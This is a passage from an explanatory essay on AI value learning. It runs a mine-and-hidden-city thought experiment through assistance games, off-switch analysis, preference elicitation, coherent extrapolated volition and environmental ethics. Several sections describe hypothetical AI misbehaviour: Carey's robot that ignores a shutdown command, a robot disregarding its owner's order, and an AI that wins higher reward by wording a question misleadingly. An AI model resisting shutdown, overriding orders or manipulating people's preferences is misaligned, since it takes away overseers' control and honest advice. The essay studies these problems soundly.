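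These were small worlds with simple reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot initially assigns some probability to a reward function close to the true one. They expect further progress to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows why an assistant needs to ask questions. Alice tests an assistant that buys plane tickets, and adjusts its reward function until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. None of her tests made her think of overnight flights, which she would pay $3 to avoid. Neither the assistant nor a human in its place could tell whether she would prefer a cheap overnight flight or a more expensive daytime one. So the assistant offers her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would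 buy an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, it learns that she dislikes flying overnight. In simulations, small questions like this gave better results than plain inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when the computer picked the questions at random.

### The value of asking

An assistance game describes this cooperation more generally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot therefore has a reason to find out, without being programmed to be curious. The game also assumes that both players know the initial probability of each possible objective, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes this assumption.

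For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of these games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without telling it which house the player had in mind. With a simulated player, it cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

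The mine makes a very small assistance game. Let *p* be the probability that the owner would object to losing the city, and suppose that in this case the loss would be as bad as losing 50 units of metal. Asking the owner takes up time worth 0.01 units. If the owner answers truthfully and the AI does as it is told, the expected results are:

- digging straight through: 100 − 50*p*
- taking the detour: 99.9
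- asking first: 100 − 0.1*p* − 0.01

| *p* | Dig | Detour | Ask | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.99 | Dig |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 99.9 | 99.990 | Dig |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.989 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 75 | 99.9 | 99.94 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 52.5 | 99.9 | 99.895 | Detour |

Asking is better than digging when *p* is above about one in 5,000, and better than the detour when *p* is below 0.9. An AI that couldn't ask would take the detour whenever *p* was above one in 500.

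Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive a general formula for what an AI gains by letting a person veto its plan. Benefit and harm here are measured for the person, relative to the alternative. If the person always vetoes bad plans and allows good ones, the gain is the smaller of two products. The first is the plan's average benefit when it is good times the probability that it is good. The second is its average harm when it is bad times the probability that it is bad. For the straight route, these are 0.1 × (1 − *p*) and 49.9 × *p*. The smaller is never more than 0.1, so the AI would never ask a question if asking had a downside greater than that.

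The formula assumes a sensible person. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which would do better not to give the child an off switch. A careless owner changes the results for the mine too. If, one time in ten, an owner who would object approves the plan without reading it, asking is better than taking the detour only while *p* is below about 0.018. Above that, the AI goes round the city without asking.

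The mole-people can be worse off if the AI is able to ask about them. When *p* is 0.01, an AI that can't ask takes the detour and the city survives. If it can ask, 99 times out of 100 the owner says they don't mind, and the AI skips the detour.

### When the AI has no doubt to resolve

At *p* = 0 the AI gains nothing by asking, so it digs. No evidence can raise *p* either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. If the owner ran in and objected, the AI would have to attribute the objection to something else.

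Few designers would set *p* to zero on purpose, but leaving the city out of the AI's description of the world has much the same effect. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot that treats a person's orders as evidence of what the person wants never carries out an order unless some possible set of preferences would make that order the best choice. Suppose the mining AI describes its plans only by how much metal they yield. Digging straight through yields 100 units, the detour yields 99.9, and not mining yields 0. The owner has heard about the city and orders the detour. If the owner likes metal, the straight route is best, and if the owner dislikes metal, not mining is best. No preference about metal makes the detour better than both alternatives, so the AI disregards the order.

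In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked features the person cared about obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that simply followed orders. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. They also suggest having the robot obey everything for a while and test whether its picture of the person's preferences would have led it to follow the first order it received. If it often wouldn't have, something is probably missing from that picture, and the robot should go on obeying. This check could expose a missing feature that affects the person's orders, but it wouldn't expose the city, because the owner has never given an order with the city in mind.

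A large number of possibilities doesn't guarantee that they include what the designers overlooked, either. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant allowed for more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, but all were arrangements of blocks on a small grid.

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the safety of such systems depends on designers getting all of this right. In his example, a programming mistake gives one robot in ten a reward function with a sign error. That robot ignores an instruction to shut down because it is sure that carrying on is better. He argues that the theory could guarantee safety in practice only if the AI were unsure about everything that could possibly matter, and that the calculations would then be too large to carry out. He would prefer a shutdown command that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. That would be a real improvement for an owner who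 knows about the city, but the command helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to give it.

### Questions that create their answers

The engineer disliked lava before anybody asked her, but the mine's owner may have no view about the mole-people until the AI asks for one.

Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* is about questions like this. At any moment people have only a few of their preferences in mind, and the rest come up when something prompts them. A one-step hypothetical is a short prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that makes a person picture a situation and judge it, even if they don't give an answer. Armstrong's example, which is close to the mole-people, is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a tribe of them today.

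The prompt has to be brief and the first of its kind in perhaps a week, so that the AI records the person's reaction without changing the person. Armstrong calls this a minimal extrapolation because it covers what people would think on first meeting a new problem, not what they would think if they were wiser. An AI couldn't ask somebody every possible question, so he wants it to estimate how they would react.

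A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice they then stick to. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expects the reactions to contradict one another more than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong imagines asking somebody what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. The AI has to decide whether the morning or evening answers better represent the person, and whether a liking for handmade things is genuine or a passing reaction to a word. In practice, it might get only one or two answers before the person's attitude to the violin changed. Armstrong regards later answers as tainted, but a commenter wondered whether the early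 ones were tainted instead, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer.

The wording could matter far more for the city than for a violin. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong describes a country whose elected leader starts to behave like a tyrant. People could see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as democracy, which they should put up with until the next election. The situation has features of both, and people's view may depend on which features they notice. Similarly, the AI could accurately describe the same city to the mine's owner as a town of 10,000 people or as uncharted tunnels with an unknown burrowing species in them.

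Suppose the owner would object to the plan 90% of the time with the first wording and 5% of the time with the second. By the formula above, asking is worth 99.90 units with the first wording and 99.985 with the second. If the owner already has a preference and the answer is only evidence of it, an AI in an assistance game gains nothing by asking a misleading question, because its reward depends on what the owner really wants. But if the answer creates the preference, and the AI then counts it as what the owner really wants, the second wording gives the AI a higher expected reward, because it is more likely to produce an owner who is happy with the extra metal. The definition of an assistance game excludes this case, since the person's objective is fixed before play begins.

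An owner who learns about the city, thinks about the people in it and decides to spare them has a preference as real as anyone's, even though a question prompted it. The second wording seems wrong because it leaves out facts the owner ought to know before deciding. But the AI can't use the owner's preferences about the mole-people to work out which facts those are, since the owner doesn't have any yet. It could use the owner's general views about honest advice, if the owner has them. Otherwise the designers have to supply a standard for fair questions.

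### Choosing what to ask about

Asking the owner about everything the mine disturbs would take longer than digging it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh propose a way to ask fewer questions. Their robot sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it may not, and those it isn't sure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone unless it is told it may change them.

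In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving a box that might hold something fragile, or opening a door. The robot is unsure whether it may change some features, so it works out which of them it would change under at least one combination of permissions. No sensible route affects one of the boxes or one of the doors, whatever the user allows, so the robot needn't ask about those. If it can ask about only a few of the others, it picks the ones that minimise its regret, which is how much better it might have done by asking about different ones.

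This can protect the mole-people even if the owner never hears of their city. Suppose the AI may ask one question, and the straight route would save 0.1 units by going through the city and 5 units by draining an underground lake. The AI asks about the lake, because permission there is worth more, and the city stays on the list of things it mustn't touch.

Sometimes every plan would change something the robot isn't sure it may change, so it has to ask or do nothing. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the smallest number of questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. A few questions may be enough. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a test with 1,000 possible combinations of situation and action. The program asked nothing about most of them, and as many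 as eight questions about a few that had a large effect.

An AI that leaves unknown things alone will also miss opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their cautious robot would avoid an unexpected giant pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. In a mine, almost every rock is new in some respect. If the AI treats each of 150 unfamiliar layers as possibly worth one unit of metal to the owner if left alone, the worst case for digging through all of them is a loss of 50 units, so it won't mine.

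Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tries to make such caution temporary. The robot meets new features in batches, asks questions about each batch, and carries what it learns into the next. It becomes less cautious as the answers reduce its uncertainty. Meanwhile, it either plans for the worst case or subtracts a multiple of the variance, a measure of how far the possible rewards spread around their average, from the expected reward. In the mine with *p* = 0.001, digging has an expected value of 99.95, which is higher than the detour's. But the variance is about 2.5, so any multiple above roughly 0.02 makes the AI go round the city.

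All of these methods choose among features the AI already has. If the AI has recorded the city as part of the rock, it will ask whether it may remove the rock.

### How often language models ask

Today's assistants mostly learn from people who rate their answers. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this discourages questions, because each rating covers a single reply and a clarifying question doesn't look like a good answer. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's request as an incomplete copy of what the user has in mind. The request leaves out requirements the user took for granted and alternatives the user silently rejected, so an agent can follow it to the letter and still go against the user's intention. This description fits lava well but not the city, which is missing from the owner's intention as well as from the request.

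In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave language models a rule much like the calculation for the mine. The model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how well it would do by acting now. Then it simulates asking a question, receiving each likely answer and acting on it. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user.

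They tried this on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. When the model could see examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. The new method also did about six percentage points better than asking at every opportunity.

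Ordinary reasoning models did not make up the difference by thinking for longer. When the researchers set GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above low, it asked for very few clarifications on ambiguous questions. It seemed to spend the extra effort improving its answer to the question as it had understood it.

The method still depends on the list of things the user might mean. In the question-answering tests, the list had five entries. If one owner in a hundred would object to losing the city, and the AI drew five possible owners at random, all five would be content to lose it about 95% of the time. The AI would then see no value in asking, even though asking is worthwhile by its own calculation at *p* = 0.01. A language model may do better than random draws, since its training data includes a lot of text about people who object to massacres, but somebody has to check that it does.

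Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested what happens when users can correct a wrong answer. Their system asked fewer questions, which made sense because it could try something and let the user correct it. A mining AI shouldn't do the same with the city, where a correction would come too late. The system looks only one step ahead, and the researchers have so far tested it on simulated users, who respond to its questions, whereas a mine owner might not read them.

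## Extrapolated human wishes, and beings with wishes of their own

If the mine's owner never reads the AI's questions, the AI could predict the owner's answers. With Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, it would predict only a first reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, proposed going much further by working out what humanity as a whole would want if it knew far more and had thought for far longer.

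*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Finding someone's volition can involve more than correcting facts. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account on the reference site Arbital, lists three ways to imagine a person changed: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control. Yudkowsky's harder example is Fred, who has decided to murder Steve, supposedly to protect other people. But Fred actually hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred were closer to being that person,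 the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI predicts what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, had spent longer maturing together and were closer to the people they wish to be. It acts on those wishes where they agree. It makes these predictions from models of people's minds, without changing the people themselves.

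### How it deals with ignorance

Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation by its "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. The distance is short for Fred, who will readily agree about the diamond once somebody opens the boxes. It is almost as short for the mine's owner if the owner would want the city spared on hearing that 10,000 people live in the path of the drill, because the AI needs to add only that one fact to what the owner knows.

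People's wishes can also apply to things they have no words for. In another version of the story, Fred comes from islands where nobody has heard of AI. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is confident that Fred wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

The owner's extrapolated preferences, unlike the current ones, may well include a wish about the mole-people. Using extrapolated preferences also makes it harder for an AI to get the answer it wants by choosing its words, since a fully informed owner would know that "an unknown burrowing species" and "a town of 10,000" describe the same thing.

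Yudkowsky's original rules also favour the city because they require less agreement to stop something than to make it happen, and they allow a warning to come from a more distant extrapolation than an instruction can. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. By the same rule, a fairly uncertain prediction that people would regret losing the city could be enough to stop the mine.

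This protection is not guaranteed. Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky added that he now saw these rules as something humanity's extrapolated wishes might adopt later. He worried that building them in from the start could make the AI's first design too hard to improve.

### Whether informed people would care, and agree

Information won't save the city if the people who learn it don't care. Arbital gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. It could know everything about human beings, understand every moral argument, and still make paperclips without making a mistake. An owner who cared only about metal and a few relatives might learn all about the mole-people and still regard them as an obstacle.

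Yudkowsky expects better of most people because they wish to be better than they are. He points to the abolition of slavery, and suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages may one day look like a crime that everyone had thought harmless. But he also takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to care about kindness or fairness. The rest might support a rule letting anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. Apart from upsetting the 20%, the rule wouldn't harm any of the people whose wishes the AI consults. If the mole-people aren't human, a rule allowing the mine would likewise harm beings whose wishes the AI doesn't consult.

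The proposal also needs people's wishes to agree. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why they might. Many disagreements depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. The wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, add up. But hatred cancels only if the AI counts both sides' wishes. If people on the surface came to hate the mole-people, and the AI extrapolated only the surface people's wishes, no opposing hatred would cancel theirs.

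The AI doesn't intervene in matters where people's wishes disagree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the full proposal, gives the example of pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so it should do that, but they would disagree about toppings, so it should leave those alone. If informed people disagreed about the mole-people, the AI wouldn't intervene there either, and the owner could dig with ordinary machines.

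Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Suppose 99 people out of 100 would slightly like the extra metal, each with a strength of 0.001, and one would want the city spared, with a strength of 1. The totals are 0.099 for digging and 1 against, so the city survives. Arbital argues on similar grounds that vegans needn't take control of the AI to protect animals, because a few people who care strongly should outweigh many who hardly care.

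People who strongly want to do harm could use the same rule. Arbital's main model is a parliament of delegates, suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each delegate can spend limited influence on the issues that matter most to them. In the original version, if the delegates can't agree, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what happens if 1% of people want to create hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the other 99% can expect

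0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to hand the whole future to the 1% in return for a promise not to create hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random choice as a starting point.

Arbital also describes a check on the result. The AI first extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive, then asks whether the people who contributed to the project would accept the outcome, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If not, it tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that outcome too, the AI shuts down. The check could save the mole-people, but somebody has to decide whether they count among the "others".

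### Who gets a say

Yudkowsky's proposal covers all living humans, including people who can't take part in politics. Arbital includes infants and uncontacted tribes. If the mole-people are human, descended from miners who stayed underground, they get a say too. Their protection no longer depends on the owner's kindness, because the AI has to consider 10,000 people who very much want to live.

If the mole-people are aliens, the AI acts on their wishes only if informed humans would want it to. This is true even if it knows those wishes perfectly and has worked out what the mole-people would want after years of reflection. More information wouldn't change this, because the AI already has the information and lacks only a reason of its own to give those wishes weight.

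Arbital argues against extrapolating all mammals' wishes from the start, partly because people may be wrong about how much mammals matter. If mammals do deserve a say, informed humans can give them one later, whereas a mistaken decision to include them would be hard to reverse. Arbital also argues that people can care about animals' welfare without following their extrapolated wishes, which might be horrible. It imagines animals that choose to become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals.

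The third reply is about fairness between people. Those who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them, but not everyone would think it fair to build that protection into the AI. Living humans are also an easy group to agree on, which may prevent a fight over who controls the AI. Animals aren't paying for the project and can't withdraw their support.

Arbital concedes that the first two replies would also justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI, since the builders might be wrong to include everyone else, and everyone else's wishes might be horrible. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reply, which is a poor one for the mole-people because they can't withdraw support from a project they know nothing about. Neither can an uncontacted tribe, but Arbital includes tribes partly because it would be unkind to ignore powerless living people,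 and partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. The second reason also applies to the alien mole-people, who will be present in that future unless the AI digs through their city.

Even among humans, the boundary may be less obvious than Arbital suggests. A commenter on the page pointed out that rich people could argue for counting current influence, traditionalists for including the dead, and parents of large families for including future generations. An equal say for every living person would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

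In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the boundary for another reason. He imagines that people already share the world with AIs that have moral standing and different values. He thinks that whatever justifies giving all of humanity a say, such as fairness, would plausibly justify giving these AIs one. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice based on species. If having values different from ours justified excluding them, it would also justify excluding many humans, and perhaps everyone except the programmers.

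### Extending the proposal to every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes that the AI extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. He compares Yudkowsky's version with two that almost nobody would accept. In one, the AI extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it, and in the other, only those of men. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everyone else, and men might care about women as much as about themselves. But everyone left out would face a serious risk that this wouldn't happen.

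Moret thinks the risk to non-humans is greater. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already make animals suffer immensely on factory farms for the pleasure of eating them. If men had treated women that way, it would be even more reckless to rely on what men would want after thinking about it.

Moret is especially worried about suffering on an astronomical scale. A spacefaring civilisation might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations containing minds that suffer. Digital minds may be easy to copy, and it may be hard to tell whether they are in pain. He argues that even a small chance of such an outcome gives a very strong reason to include the possible victims. The mole-people need a say for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on astronomical suffering. Informed humans might not care enough about them.

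The first practical difficulty is deciding who is sentient. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of sentience, which might cover the ten billion grubs in the seam. If each grub had as much say as a human, the grubs would outvote the eight billion people on the surface. Giving each grub less say would require some way to decide how much less.

It is also hard to know what an extrapolated grub would want. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that the AI would make the changes in a model of the animal's mind. He admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like. Yudkowsky raises a similar problem with infants. A baby doesn't want to become a human adult. Its genes and its parents supply that goal, so extrapolating the baby's mind alone might produce something very strange. A grub doesn't want to learn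 to reason like a human either, and the AI would have to decide what counts as a wiser grub.

Predators seem to be another danger, since their extrapolated wishes might be violent. Moret answers that their victims' wishes would count too, and that the wish to avoid unbearable suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have. This is a good reply to the fear of all-powerful animal tyrants, but a weaker one to the worry that the extrapolated wishes of ten billion squirrels would turn farmers' fields into forest.

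Including future beings creates a different problem. Suppose the AI tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create a trillion digital minds whose only wish is for a certain light to stay on, which would reduce the eight billion humans to less than 1% of the total. It could then satisfy nearly everyone by leaving the light on. Moret proposes counting only the beings that exist when each decision is made, and adding new ones as they come into existence. The existing beings would know that any minds they created would get a say, so he expects them to be careful about creating more. But a majority that wanted to keep its power could deliberately create more minds that agreed with it.

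Moret leaves open whether anyone should try this. An AI designed to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. An error that reversed the AI's goal would be worse, because it would then work against the wishes of every sentient being. Trying to include non-humans could also provoke opponents and leave the animals worse off. Yudkowsky's version is far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI, according to Arbital, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that a sufficiently accurate model of a person might itself be a person.

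### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the usual roles by imagining that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. He tells the story through short memoirs by these humans.

In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and rush to spear anteaters. They never study anything beyond these tasks. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know why, or whether they should do anything about it. They keep helping the surviving ants and aren't especially troubled as the colonies collapse.

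The later memoirs give the humans different kinds of freedom:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Whatever brings the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters, release them beside the colonies and spear them |
| Study in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and many colonies collapse |
| Tell the ants what they learn, but not intervene | The ants can't understand infectious disease |
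| Use their knowledge, but only in actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood more | A council of humans tries to guess what that is |

Two things go wrong in the first memoir. The ants lose existing colonies that they want to keep, and the humans never develop science or, presumably, many other things that people value, such as literature. The ants have no preferences about these things, and in the story the humans don't miss them. Conitzer asks whether the arrangement could work well for the ants, and takes no position on whether the humans ought to be free.

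The mole-people's city is like the colonies. It exists, its inhabitants want to keep it, and an AI can protect it by leaving it alone. Leaving things alone doesn't protect a science that nobody has started, and nobody is there to complain about its absence. A penalty for side effects wouldn't help, because the AI changes nothing by failing to start a science. The lava robot's caution, which makes it avoid whatever its designers didn't foresee, wouldn't help either.

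Such caution can even cause the second kind of loss. If the humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise, they are less likely to do something like breed anteaters, but they also can't use the antifungal. Yudkowsky's rule about cheesecake similarly lets people's distant future selves protect things that exist, but makes it much harder for them to bring about anything that people today couldn't understand.

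The two losses can be connected, of course. In the first memoir the colonies collapse partly because the humans have no science.

Extrapolating the ants' wishes is difficult when it involves goods they can't imagine. In the last memoir, the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. The council's members disagree, and they can't ask the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. The council could instead try to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would reflect the council's idea of what is good for ants.

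So extrapolation suits the mine's owner much better than the ants. The owner has to learn that a city exists but already knows what a city is, while an ant would need a different mind to want science.

### Counting every being's preferences equally

A simpler way to give the alien mole-people a say is for the AI to skip the extrapolation and try to satisfy as many preferences as possible, giving equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever holds them. This is preference utilitarianism. Carlsmith understands why it attracts people who doubt that there are objective moral facts and don't want to impose their own will on the world, since it lets them act on everyone's combined will instead.

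Even if the AI gives the mole-people equal weight, it could still destroy their city. Suppose the extra 0.1 units of metal would slightly benefit all eight billion people on the surface. The AI digs through the city if their combined benefit is worth more than 10,000 lives. The average benefit per person would only have to exceed one 800,000th of a life, or a little under an hour of an eighty-year life, and cheaper cars might provide that.

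Carlsmith thinks the view also fails because of possible people, paperclip-maximisers and sadists.

Possible people are a problem because the AI's decisions affect who will exist. If it counts everyone who will exist after it acts, it can replace the mole-people with a million minds that only want the mine to stay open. If it counts only those who exist now, it has no reason to avoid poisoning water that nobody will drink for 200 years, unless someone alive today minds. *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* raises the question of whether such an AI should add up every logically possible utility function and, if not, how it should weight them. Weighting them all equally wouldn't help the city, because for every possible mind that wants it to stand, there is another that wants it gone just as much.

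Paperclip-maximisers have preferences, so an AI that counts all preferences equally must count theirs. If there were enough of them, the AI would turn the city and everything else into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks their wishes should count for something. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money making paperclips, and sees no more reason to stop them than to stop stamp collectors. But even if they came to control most of the universe's resources honestly and without harming anyone, he would consider it a catastrophic waste to turn nearly all of those resources into paperclips. A preference utilitarian can't call this a waste if most beings want it.

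Suppose each of the 10,000 mole-people wants to avoid torture with a strength of 1, and each of a million sadists wants to watch it with a strength of 0.02. The totals are 10,000 against torture and 20,000 for it. The obvious remedy is to ignore malicious preferences, but then the AI needs a standard for judging them that doesn't come from adding preferences up. Extrapolation would help with sadists who, like Fred, wish they were different, but not with those who are happy as they are.

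Carlsmith favours giving other beings' preferences some weight while also respecting the kind of boundaries that liberal societies already recognise. People shouldn't kill, enslave or steal from those with different values, and should help them when it takes little effort. In his view, a person who woke up among peaceful aliens devoted to making paperclips should mostly leave them alone, however dull their civilisation seemed. An AI with values like these would go round the mole-people's city even if it had no interest in how they lived. The same boundaries would let sadists have odd hobbies but would forbid them to torture anyone, even at home.

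He admits this ethic is far from settled. It isn't clear, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, so the AI might not know what it owed the grubs. Even if everyone respected each other's boundaries, the world could lose all its love, joy and beauty unless beings who cared about those things had enough power to preserve them.

A crystal cave or a painting has no preferences, so giving it an equal say changes nothing. Extrapolating human wishes could still protect the cave, since people who have never heard of its crystals might want to keep them if they knew. It may be unclear whether a grub or a computer program has preferences. niplav (2023), a blogger unconvinced by preference utilitarianism, asks which physical structures can be said to have preferences and how anyone could identify them.

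## The last man and the species nobody has described

A forest, like a crystal cave, has no preferences. In the 1970s, environmental philosophers asked what would be wrong with destroying a forest that nobody would miss. Economists had faced a similar problem a little earlier, when they tried to put a price on canyons and whales that most people would never see.

### Nobody left to object

The philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, published the last man argument in 1973 in *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* In the argument's scenario, civilisation has collapsed and one man survives, with no people to come after him. He kills every animal and plant he can reach, and we can suppose he does so painlessly.

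Routley's target was a principle he found at the root of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. It closely resembles the first step of the case for digging, which lets the AI do anything the owner's preferences don't oppose. The argument against it can be put like this:

1. An act is wrong only if it goes against the interests or preferences of some human being.
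2. The last man's act goes against no human being's interests or preferences, since he is the only one left and he wants to do it.
3. So, if step 1 is true, he does nothing wrong.
4. But he does do something wrong.
5. So step 1 is false.

Anyone who wants to keep step 1 has to deny step 2 or step 4. In the philosopher Katie McShane's version of the case, the last person destroys the natural world by pushing a button. She explains that theories that base moral obligations on human interests have trouble with this case, because on those theories the obligations end when humans and their interests do.

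The example needs two more assumptions before it tests this. A reader might condemn the last man only for the sake of the animals, which have interests of their own, so we must assume that the animals have already died out and only a forest remains. We must also assume that nobody ever cared about this forest, because many of the dead hoped that forests would outlive them, and if a wish can still count after death, step 2 is false.

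Readers may also be reacting to a man who enjoys destruction. Routley's second version avoids this by replacing him with a large population who know that they can't have children. They clear the remaining forests for quarries and plantations, for ordinary reasons such as meeting their needs or keeping everybody employed. The number of versions helps explain why Lamb, in *The Last Man*, spent a whole article on exactly how the example goes and what it doesn't show.

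The last man still differs from the mine's owner because he knows about the forest and wants it gone, whereas the owner has no view about the mole-people. Telling the owner about their city might save it, but telling the last man about the forest wouldn't save it, because he already knows.

### The case for letting him do it

Some philosophers deny step 4. They think a thing can be valuable only to somebody, just as it can be poisonous only to some organism. Once the last man is dead, nobody will be worse off if the planet is bare rock instead of forest. On their view, people recoil because they picture the burnt forest, which adds a spectator to a story that has none. People have also learned to object to burning forests from real cases, in which somebody nearly always does get hurt, and they keep objecting out of habit when the case is invented.

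Someone who holds that the trees have no value apart from people can still fault the last man's character. In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hill asked what sort of person would cover a garden with asphalt. He suggested that such a person might lack humility, and the same could be true of the last man.

But nobody would think badly of the last man for spending his final days crushing gravel, and it is hard to explain why felling trees shows a worse character unless trees are worth more than gravel. Perhaps people who enjoy killing trees tend to be dangerous to other people, but the last people clear their forests to keep one another in work and are no danger to anyone. The point about habit proves too much, because people also learned to object to cruelty from ordinary cases, and that is no reason to think the last man may torture the last cat.

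A quicker defence defines "value" as value to humans, which makes step 1 true by definition. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, reply that people already understood words like "moral" and "value" before anybody offered this definition, and that ordinary usage doesn't restrict them to humans. The definition is therefore a substantive claim that others are free to reject.

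Denying step 4 is consistent and less harsh than it sounds. A person who thinks all value is value to someone can condemn the mine, because a city matters to the people living in it, and still allow the last man to burn his trees. The view excludes non-human mole-people only if it is restricted to value to humans.

### Minding from a distance

Another answer keeps value dependent on valuers but doesn't require them to be present. People can have preferences about what happens after they die, as does the person who wants their name to stay on a departing spacecraft. Most people who hear about the last man would prefer today that the forest outlive him. So destroying it is bad by the standards of actual people who understand what a forest is, even though none of them will be alive to see it. The same answer covers things nobody has heard of, if people would mind losing them once they knew about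 them. This is the idea behind extrapolated preferences.

Most people would probably find this answer natural, but it leaves open whose attitudes count. The last man could be a botanist who knows more about the forest than any reader and still wants it gone. To condemn him, we have to appeal to someone else's attitudes, and choosing someone who loves forests settles the question in advance.

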